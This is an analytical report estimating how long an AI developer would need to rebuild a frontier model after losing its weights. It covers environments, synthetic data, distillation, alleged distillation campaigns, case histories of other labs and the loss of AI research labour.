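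When both the environments and the web text are missing, the rebuild takes as long as replacing the environments. Losing the text as well adds no time, because engineers can collect and filter it while the experts write tasks. If the suppliers still have copies of most of the environments, replacing the text takes longest. A developer planning for this kind of loss would therefore gain more from a spare copy of its environments than from one of its web text, though both are cheap.

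The 50,000 tasks in this example cost $50 million to write, about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year, but they add 32 to 74 days. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, training on the tasks would cost more than twice as much as writing them, though writing them takes longer.

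The result depends heavily on the size of the collection. If the developer had spent $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 each, it would have a million of them, and the same thousand people would need almost five years to replace them. Twenty thousand people could in theory do it in 12.5 weeks, but few companies could check that much work properly. The developer would more likely buy whatever suppliers could deliver immediately, have experts write the tasks it needed most, and train on a smaller collection. That would give it a usable model within months, but it might wait much longer for one as good as the model it lost.

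## Experiments in training new models on the outputs of others

Developers use their earlier models to rewrite web pages, solve practice problems and grade attempts. A developer that loses all its weights also loses some of the tools it used to make them. But it can still train a new model on any surviving text that its old models wrote and on the outputs of other companies' models.

### How older models help to make new ones

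Many web pages are repetitive or badly written, so developers use models to improve them before pre-training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers prompt a trained model to rewrite a web document as better prose or as questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the original document, so the rewriting model needn't be very capable. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different instructions, models and sources, then used the best combination to make a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Developers could still train on that dataset if the model that wrote it were lost.

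The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using a much larger predecessor, with 480 billion weights, to write questions and answers based on web pages. The model could skip pages that were too poor. When the Qwen team tried rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, the results sometimes contained invented references, so the team allowed only rewriting that preserved the original content. A developer that lost the model it used to generate training data and replaced it with a weaker one would have to watch for the same problem.

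Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on older models too. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites technical reports on five Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, as evidence that artificial data are central to RL for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. None of the five developers released those data.

### The chain behind Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one such chain. Qwen3 is a family of eight models, the largest with 235 billion weights, and Alibaba trained them on about 36 trillion tokens. It used Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model that can read images, to extract text from PDF documents, and then Qwen2.5 to clean up the text. This added trillions of tokens, and Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions generated trillions more.

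For Qwen3's post-training, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to filter out practice problems that were hard to check or that Qwen2.5-72B could solve without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem, and people checked the answers by hand for problems it kept failing. Alibaba trained Qwen3 briefly on a selection of the good solutions before starting RL.

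| Job | Model that did it | What survives if the outputs were stored |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and cleaning PDF text | Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 | The cleaned text |
| Writing textbooks, questions and code | Three Qwen2.5 models | The finished documents |
| Selecting practice problems | Qwen2.5-72B | The selected problems |
| Writing worked solutions | QwQ-32B | The solutions |
| Writing examples for a later stage | A partly trained Qwen3 | The examples |
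| Grading answers during RL | Qwen2.5-72B and a model trained on human preferences | Old grades, but no way to grade new answers |
| Teaching six smaller models | Two larger Qwen3 models | The teachers' written answers, but not their feedback on new attempts |

Alibaba has published Qwen's weights, so it couldn't lose them in the sense meant here. But a developer with a similar chain of private models could repeat most of the recipe after losing their weights, because the first five jobs in the table produce files it can reuse.

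### What breaks when the whole chain is gone

Grading is the main job that a developer can't do with stored text. Qwen3's last post-training stage used both model graders and rule-based checks on more than 20 kinds of task. That stage raised the 32-billion-weight model's score on Alibaba's internal tool-use test from 70.4 to 85.5, but slightly lowered its scores in mathematics and coding. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't separate the effects of the model graders and the rules. Still, losing the graders would probably hurt general skills most, since a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem.

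An open-weight model can fill some of these gaps. In *Autodata* (2026), researchers used the open-weight Kimi-K2.6 to grade a model with 4 billion weights as it practised on 1,300 examples. The small model's score on the harder of two tests rose from 0.37 to 0.63 out of 1. With the same number of examples written by a simpler method, it reached only 0.50. The test questions came from the same process as the first set of examples, which probably inflates the result. Grading a small model's work is also much easier than grading a frontier model's hardest work.

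If the rewritten text is also lost, a small open model can produce more. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model for phones, for which Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of low-quality web text. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on text that was originally of higher quality. A well-resourced project has enough computing power to do this at a much larger scale. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 72 billion weights needs about 7×10^23 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. The 200,000-chip cluster from the earlier calculations could do that in about eight hours at 5 percent utilization, not counting the time to process the source documents.

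Some generators would be harder to replace. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that pre-trains a model until it stops improving, retrains the generator to write text that model can still learn from, and then continues pre-training on the new text. Stored outputs would fit the old model's weaknesses at each point in training, which the new model may not share. The developer could try the old text anyway, or adapt an open model into a new generator.

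A developer that refused to use any outside model would have to retrain its own series of models in order. If each year's largest run takes five times as much computation as the previous year's, repeating all the earlier runs would add only about a quarter to the computation for the newest one. The bigger problem would be time, because each model would need some post-training before it could write or grade training material well enough for the next.

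### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3) and then choosing one. In the simplest form of distillation, the developer collects questions, has a teacher model answer them, discards the wrong answers, and trains a student model to predict the remaining answers token by token.

Suppose the teacher has written "The film was surprisingly" and gives the next word a 50 percent chance of being "good", 30 percent "funny" and 20 percent "dull". If it chooses "good", a student that sees only the text learns to make "good" more likely. A student that sees the probabilities learns about all three words at once. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which for each token is

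difference = sum over all possible tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

This is zero only when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's.

The student may also make mistakes that the teacher never makes, so copying good solutions doesn't teach it to recover from those mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given at each token. This method gives feedback on every token, whereas RL might give a 10,000-token attempt a single score.

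On-policy distillation needs a running teacher model whose output probabilities are available. In practice that means having the teacher's weights, as *Confucius3-Math* (2025) points out. *Confucius3-Math* used only RL to post-train its mathematics model, which took 13,109 chip-hours and cost about $26,000. Using DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher would have required at least one more server to run it.

A developer could store the probabilities before losing the weights, but they take up a lot of space. Qwen3-8B calculates its 152,000 probabilities from a list of 4,096 numbers, and *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) shows that a fixed set of fewer than 4,097 of them can't give a new model everything the full set would. At two bytes each, storing 4,097 probabilities per token for ten billion tokens would take about 82 terabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for the text alone.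 Most developers are therefore likely to have only text, perhaps with a few of the highest probabilities.

### What students learn and what they miss

Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-weight model that had already learned from larger models' written answers. Before either method was applied, the model scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. RL raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 chip-hours, and also did better than RL on tests of coding and science. This is strong evidence that a good teacher saves time, but the comparison doesn't count the time needed to train the teachers.

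The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation, unlike RL, taught the student to solve new problems. The share of the 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent after distillation and stayed at 90.0 percent after RL. There are only 30 problems, so the two methods differed by one problem, as they also did on the 2025 competition.

DeepSeek's R1 gives a better idea of what a student model learns from text alone. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, with no RL afterwards. Alibaba later tested R1 and four of these students.

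| Test | R1, 671 billion weights | 32 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 50.4 | 28.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.0 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.3 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 13.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 33.8 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions over several turns) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 13.3 |

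The largest student came within 8 points of R1 on the 2024 competition but was 20 points behind on the 2025 one, which took place after DeepSeek had released the models. Its score for following instructions was less than half of R1's. A student can therefore score well on a familiar test and still be far behind its teacher on others.

The students' small size explains only some of this. Alibaba's own 8-billion-weight model, trained with on-policy distillation, scored 71.2 at following instructions, against 71.9 for the largest Qwen3 model. R1's students probably did badly because of what their examples covered or how they were trained. But Alibaba's small model was still well behind in harder mathematics, scoring 67.3 on the 2025 competition against 81.5 for the large one.

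A developer rebuilding a lost model would have an advantage over these students, because its new base model could be as large as the old one. That should remove much of the gap due to size, but a gap would remain wherever the stored text contained too few examples.

### When the teacher is weaker than the lost model

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for how well a student model will predict text when trained on a teacher model's outputs. As the student's size and training data grow without limit, its error approaches the teacher's error, so copying a weaker teacher more accurately can't restore a stronger model. But a stronger teacher can make the student's results worse if it is too far ahead of the student.

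The same research found that distillation beats ordinary pre-training if a teacher already exists, but only up to an amount of computation that depends on the student's size. If the developer must train the teacher first and wants only one student, it should use ordinary pre-training. A developer that has lost its weights therefore shouldn't rebuild an old model just to help pre-train the new one, although it may need the old model for other purposes.

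The student can outperform its teacher if it also learns from something other than the teacher's answers. After brief training on QwQ-32B's solutions, Qwen3's largest model started RL with a score of 70.1 on the 2024 AIME. Over 170 steps of RL on 3,995 problems, its score rose to 85.1, above QwQ-32B's 79.5. So a weaker teacher can provide a starting point, but this student was seven times as large as its teacher, and mathematics answers are easy to check. Improving on the teacher may be much harder at tasks that take days or can't be scored automatically.

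*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a way to learn from weaker models without copying their overall level. It builds an artificial teacher from a strong base model and two weaker models, one better than the other:

artificial teacher = strong base + α × (better weak model − worse weak model)

The subtraction removes what the weak models have in common, including their shared limitations, and keeps what makes one better than the other. The number α sets how strongly this difference affects the strong model. If α is too small, the student hardly improves, and if it is too large, the artificial teacher becomes unreliable. A developer could apply the method to its rebuilt base model, using two open-weight models with a compatible vocabulary. The method wouldn't work with services that return only text.

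### Which teachers survive

Stored answers are the only surviving material from a model as capable as the lost one. The developer would also have better records than any outsider, if it kept them. For example, reinforcement learning produces many scored attempts. A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with 8,000 attempts per step would leave 8 million attempts, which would occupy about 640 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens each. But these files may be on the same storage as the weights, and customer agreements may require the developer to delete conversations or forbid training on them.

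Stored answers can't help with new questions, but a running copy of the old model could. Someone outside the company might still have one that answers questions but whose weights nobody can extract, though this would relax the premise of total loss. The copy would help a great deal, because it could solve the problems that the new model found hardest and grade the new model's attempts. Its speed would matter. At 100,000 tokens per second, it would take about 12 days to write 100 billion tokens.

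Open-weight models are available on the first day. The developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, see all the output probabilities, and use the models for on-policy distillation. But open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed models.

Rivals' public services may offer a teacher model as good as the lost one or better, but they generally return text without the full token probabilities and may hide much of the reasoning. Anthropic, for instance, provides summaries of Claude's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. Its terms also forbid the kind of large-scale copying it has accused others of. A developer that wanted to use a rival's model openly would need permission, which the rival might refuse or charge a great deal for.

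### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI alleged in 2026

American companies say that several Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones without permission and on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), which gives no volumes. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

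In June, Ofonagoro reported a similar accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic had raised the alleged total for Alibaba to 151 million and accused six other Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
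| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

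Anthropic gave no volumes in September for the remaining two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It alleged that SenseTime had bought stored conversations with Claude from data vendors. If such a market exists, a developer that had lost its records might be able to buy back some of its lost model's answers.

In a joint advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. They describe distillation as the core of six companies' development and claim that it significantly shortens their development times, without giving a figure. Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale until later in 2025.

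The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who responded to the agencies by calling the accusations groundless and saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

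Anthropic has a commercial interest and has used the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Its volume figures are probably the most reliable part, since it can count requests to its own service, though outsiders can't check which company sent them. It is far less clear how much the campaigns helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector. But Anthropic reports that, in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use.

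The volumes are large for post-training but small for pre-training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what Qwen3 used in pre-training. All the accused developers could pre-train their own models, and they allegedly used Claude for much more than sample answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used it to write tasks and grade outputs, and Alibaba used it to help build RL environments. So even if the accusations are entirely true, they show developers adding distillation to a full training process rather than replacing that process with it.

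### Restarting from an open-weight model

A developer can also skip pre-training by continuing to train an open-weight model. Qwen3's licence, for example, allows this. The developer could then apply its own post-training data, environments and graders.

How much time this saves depends on the developer's computers. On the 200,000-chip cluster, pre-training with 10^26 FLOP takes only about six days, so a developer would gain little by accepting someone else's weaker base model. A run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 434 days, and the developer would almost certainly want to use an open model in the meantime. But the open model would then fall much further short of the lost one, so RL would have to improve it more.

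Using an unfamiliar model also brings extra work, because the developer's software may be tuned to a different design and its old settings may not suit the new weights. The developer would also have to check the model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, since it hadn't controlled the training. Most developers with enough chips would probably do better to pre-train their own base model. While that runs, engineers could test their environments and replacement graders on an open model and repair whatever had broken.

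### How much time distillation could save

The earlier estimate for losing only the weights was 88 days on the faster cluster, of which 42 were RL. Suppose an open-weight teacher is as good as the lost model was halfway through its RL, and on-policy distillation reaches that level in a tenth of the time that RL took. Distillation then replaces the first 21 days of RL with about 2 days, which saves 19 days. The developer still has to do the other 21 days of RL, because no surviving teacher is better than the lost model was at the halfway point.

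| Plan | 200,000 newer chips | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, all of the RL | 88 days | 111 days |
| New base model, distillation replaces half of the RL | 69 days | 92 days |
| Open-weight model as the starting point, half of the RL remaining | 61 days | 61 days |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that an open-weight model can become as good as the lost one with no more RL than a new base model would need, and it leaves out the work of adapting to an unfamiliar design. The second row is more plausible, but its tenfold saving comes from Alibaba's small model and is in chip-hours, not days. The first half of the RL, which distillation replaces, may also be the quicker half. If it consisted of short tasks and took only 14 of the 42 days, distillation would save about 13 days instead of 19.

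Stored answers from the lost model could save more time than an open-weight teacher, since they show what the model could do at the end of its training. A model that uses 450 billion weights for each token, Nesov's guess for some Claude Opus 4 models, could in principle train on 300 billion tokens of stored answers in just over an hour on the faster cluster. But the models trained on R1's outputs suggest that a model trained only on stored text can still be weak at skills the examples don't cover well. The developer would have to find those gaps and use RL to fill them.

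Distillation wouldn't shorten the safety testing much either. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over when another developer distils it. A developer that used its own records could include examples of the old model refusing dangerous requests, but would still need to test whether the new model had learned to refuse them. With 10 days to clean its systems, 6 for pre-training and 30 for testing, the rebuild would take 46 days even if stored answers replaced all of the RL.

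## Case histories of teams that retrained a model or caught up

Adding up the stages of a rebuild can miss the time people spend deciding, waiting and fixing mistakes, which the histories of real teams include. None of these teams had lost its weights, but one retrained a model it already knew how to make, and others had to catch up without things that a rebuilding developer would probably still have.

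### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In April 2025, OpenAI published *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on that model. Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI now knew. Alex Paino, who had led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, thought five to ten people could probably do it. GPT-4 had originally taken hundreds of people. Paino said OpenAI had more or less done this already, because a small team had used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model about as capable as GPT-4.

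The recording also suggests what the extra people do the first time. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the conversation, emphasises how closely the machine-learning and systems teams had to work together and how many unexpected problems they met. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4, because no single cluster had enough chips and the run had to span several. Training was slow at first, but the expected finishing date came much closer as engineers fixed faults. They also traced an error that appeared only once every hundred or thousand steps. A developer that still had the repaired software could skip most of this work.

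Paino estimated how many people would be needed, though, not how many days. A team of five has to wait just as long as a team of five hundred for the chips to finish training. The five would also be relying on clusters, datasets and training software that many others had built and that OpenAI still had.

GPT-4 was also an old model by then. OpenAI released GPT-4o 21 months after it finished training GPT-4. If the computation needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, matching GPT-4 after 21 months would have taken 4 to 15 percent of the original computation. A developer that lost its newest model would have far less of this progress to draw on. The case is good evidence that a rerun needs few people once the recipe works, but little evidence of how long a rerun takes at the frontier.

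### Teams that had less to start with

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of 12, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company had no models, training software or large cluster of its own. Four months later it announced Grok-1, which did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse than GPT-4. Grok-2, in August 2024, was roughly as good as GPT-4. For Grok 3, xAI built a new data centre in Memphis, and says it took 122 days to get the first 100,000 H100s running. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was among the best models available.

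xAI took 19 months to reach the frontier, and training Grok 3 took about three of them. Its starting position was similar to that of a developer that had lost everything except money and some experienced staff. In one respect xAI's task was harder than a rebuild, because its competitors kept improving, while a rebuilding developer only has to get back to where it was.

DeepSeek was missing just one method it needed to match OpenAI's o1. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and explained that it had used RL to teach the model to reason at length, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning. After 130 days, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and coding. The company's paper on R1 lists about 200 authors. The main RL runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total, on 512 chips. DeepSeek spent the rest of the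 130 days on other work, including experiments and finishing V3, the base model for R1.

DeepSeek had a head start, because in February 2024 it had published the RL algorithm it later used for R1. It may also have used OpenAI's outputs for distillation, as OpenAI alleges. But another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released a comparable reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, so DeepSeek's success wasn't a fluke.

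Meta had chips, data, money and its old weights in 2025, but its training methods no longer produced frontier models. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which hired dozens of researchers from competitors and later cut about 600 jobs, mostly in older teams. In April 2026, just over nine months after its creation, the lab released its first model, Muse Spark. Meta said it had completely rebuilt its training methods and software, and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Muse Spark was competitive on many tests, but Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and long tasks.

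| Team | What it lacked | Staff | Computers | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, retraining GPT-4 | Nothing | 5 to 10, by Paino's estimate | Not published | Not published |
| DeepSeek, matching o1 | The method for training reasoning | About 200 authors | 2,048 chips for V3, 512 for R1's RL | 4 months |
| Meta, getting close to the frontier | A competitive recipe | Dozens of new researchers, plus existing staff | More than a million chips planned by the end of 2025 | 9 months |
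| xAI, matching GPT-4 | Models, code, data and a large cluster | 12 founders, then a growing staff | Tens of thousands of chips | 13 months |
| xAI, reaching the frontier | The same | The same | At least 100,000 chips | 19 months |

These times should be upper limits for a developer rebuilding its model with the same resources, because all the teams that caught up had to find out things that it would have in its records or its staff's memories. Since DeepSeek took four months, a delay of about three months seems reasonable if only the weights were lost. If data and code were lost too but the staff remained, the delay should be shorter than xAI's 13 to 19 months, and probably shorter than Meta's nine.

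These limits are less certain than they look because they come only from teams that succeeded. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, in March 2024. Seventeen months later it released MAI-1-preview, a model trained on about 15,000 H100s that entered a popular public ranking in 13th place. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted its own work on advanced models for most of that time, which may explain part of the gap with the leading models. Even so, money and experienced researchers don't guarantee a frontier model within a year and a half.

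### What the staff know and what nobody wrote down

Some of what a team knows is tacit, a problem historians have studied in nuclear weapons programmes. In the GPT-4.5 recording, OpenAI's researchers said that about half the times a training run looked bad, it turned out to be fine. Telling a healthy run from a faulty one takes practice, and the training code contains no rule for it. Stopping a healthy run wastes days, and so does ignoring a real fault.

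Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, can leak. Many of these, such as casual conversations and conference talks, don't involve hacking. A developer that had lost its central files could look for its methods in the places they leak from, including employees' hard drives and messages, and the memories of executives as well as engineers. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, but with the weights gone, engineers could no longer examine the old model to settle a question about its design.

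Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, giving each person access only to the information their job requires. Under their stricter security levels, fewer devices hold insights and fewer people know the whole recipe. This makes theft harder but also leaves fewer accidental backups.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a recipe has 20 essential parts that nobody wrote down, and each employee has a 20 percent chance of being unavailable after the loss. If n people know each part, then

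chance that every part survives = (1 − 0.2^n)^20

| People who know each part | Chance that every part survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent |
| 2 | 44 percent |
| 3 | 85 percent |
| 5 | 99 percent |

The calculation assumes that people leave independently. But a rival may hire a whole team, or one incident may affect everyone in an office, so the real chances are lower. The remaining staff can usually work out a lost part again by experiment, but each one takes time.

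Compartmentalization could slow recovery even if everyone stayed. Engineers who have seen only one stage can't easily help with another, and managers would have to decide whether to relax the rules just when they were most worried about intruders. But separate networks can stop an attack from spreading, which makes the code and data more likely to survive. The developer could keep most of this protection and avoid most of the delay by storing a complete, tested copy of the recipe offline and giving a few people access.

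Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2. That combination suits recovery well because the know-how stays widely spread. They expect that protecting insights at level 4 or 5 would restrict travel, communication and daily work in ways that conflict sharply with productivity. Such restrictions would slow all of a developer's work, including rebuilding.

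### When the lost models were also research staff

The teams in these histories relied mainly on human researchers. A developer that lost its weights in late 2026 would also lose the models that were doing part of its research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

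In a follow-up in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

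It's hard to say how much slower research would be without these models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, based on benchmark scores, and reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

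If s is the speed-up over the old rate and a is the share of the acceleration due to AI, then

pace without AI ÷ pace with AI = (1 + (1 − a)(s − 1)) ÷ s

Without AI, Anthropic would progress at 62 percent of its current pace if s is 1.9 and a is 0.8. With a still at 0.8, it would progress at 82 percent of its current pace if s is 1.3 and 47 percent if s is 3.

AI's share may be lower than METR's guess. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the effect of that computing power separately brings AI's share below half. If AI's share were exactly half, Anthropic would keep 76 percent of its current pace. A developer that lost its weights would still have the chips that provide this part of the speedup, though it might need many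 of them for the rerun.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that losing the models would mean losing far more labour than these figures suggest. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so to double its pace, AI has to speed up the search for better methods perhaps two- to threefold. That search depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold.

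Tadepalli uses a similar model, originally from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

In this model, cutting labour to a tenth slows software progress to 28 percent of its former speed. A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a much smaller loss. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. In the model, losing 40 percent of labour slows progress only to 76 percent of its former speed. But the trade was hypothetical, and respondents might have been willing to give up more.

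| Basis of the estimate | What slows down | Pace that remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff survey | Software progress | 76 percent |
| METR's central speed-up, half due to AI | All progress on well-specified tasks | 76 percent |
| METR's central speed-up, 80 percent due to AI | All progress on well-specified tasks | 62 percent |
| METR's high speed-up, 80 percent due to AI | All progress on well-specified tasks | 47 percent |
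| Cotra's tenfold gain in labour | Software progress | About 30 percent |

Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimated speed-up also depends on how METR measured it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, Anthropic would keep 77 percent of its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

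### Why the rebuild slows less than the research

These figures are about discovering new methods, whereas a rebuild mostly repeats old ones. Pre-training and reinforcement learning take the same time on the same chips regardless of who supervises them. The earlier estimate of 88 days for losing only the weights included 48 days for those two stages and 40 for cleaning systems and testing the model, which depend more on labour.

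Suppose that both estimates in the next table assume the lost models are still available to help, and that without them all the labour slows to the same pace. The second column adds 40 days for rewriting lost pre-training software, which has to happen before training can start.

| Pace of the labour | Weights lost | Weights and pre-training software lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 88 days | 128 days |
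| 75 percent | 101 days | 155 days |
| 60 percent | 115 days | 181 days |
| 50 percent | 128 days | 208 days |
| 30 percent | 181 days | 315 days |

Losing the AI workforce therefore does the most harm when the developer has also lost its software. The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for the weights-only case, because the 10 days for cleaning systems come from Maersk, which did the work in 2017 without AI agents, and part of the testing is spent waiting for a model to finish its tasks.

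But people may have become worse at doing the work without AI. OpenAI's September report describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. Its members could resume them, but newer staff may never have had to fix such problems themselves. If agents wrote much of the code, there may also be parts that no employee knows well.

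### How far other models could fill in

A developer could replace some of the lost labour on the first day by using open-weight models or paying for a competitor's service. These substitutes would be less useful the further they were behind the lost model. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October. If better models account for all of that increase, an agent three months behind would complete about 36 percent of these tasks instead of 46, and one six months behind would complete about 26 percent.

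Anthropic's figures suggest a steeper loss. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. A substitute model six months behind might therefore lead very little of the work, though it could still help. But some of the increase must come from staff learning to delegate, a skill they would keep, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

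Agents can do some of the work in a rerun well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An older or weaker model could probably still do much of the monitoring. It would be less useful for rewriting lost serving code, but people have to do much of that work even with the best agents.

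Competitors might not let a developer use their models. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. The developer may also not want to enter its training code into a rival's model. Open-weight models avoid both problems, since the developer can run them on its own chips.

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers switched quickly to other models after the company restricted the use of Astra, its most capable model. The number of chips assigned to RL work on models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent in a week, but OpenAI found that extra work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the decline. The chips stayed busy, though the new work may have been less valuable. A total loss of weights would also have destroyed those other models, which were OpenAI's own.

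The developer would depend on substitutes for only part of the rebuild. On the 200,000-chip cluster, it would have a new model halfway through reinforcement learning after about 37 days, if cleaning took 10 days. That model could start helping with research, within limits, and by the end of reinforcement learning it should be about as capable as the old one. If the labour ran at 60 percent of its usual pace only until then, losing the weights alone would take 95 days to repair instead of 115, and losing the pre-training software as well would take 161 days instead of 181. The lower figures assume that the developer lets the new model help with its own testing, the job for which the developer has least reason to trust it.

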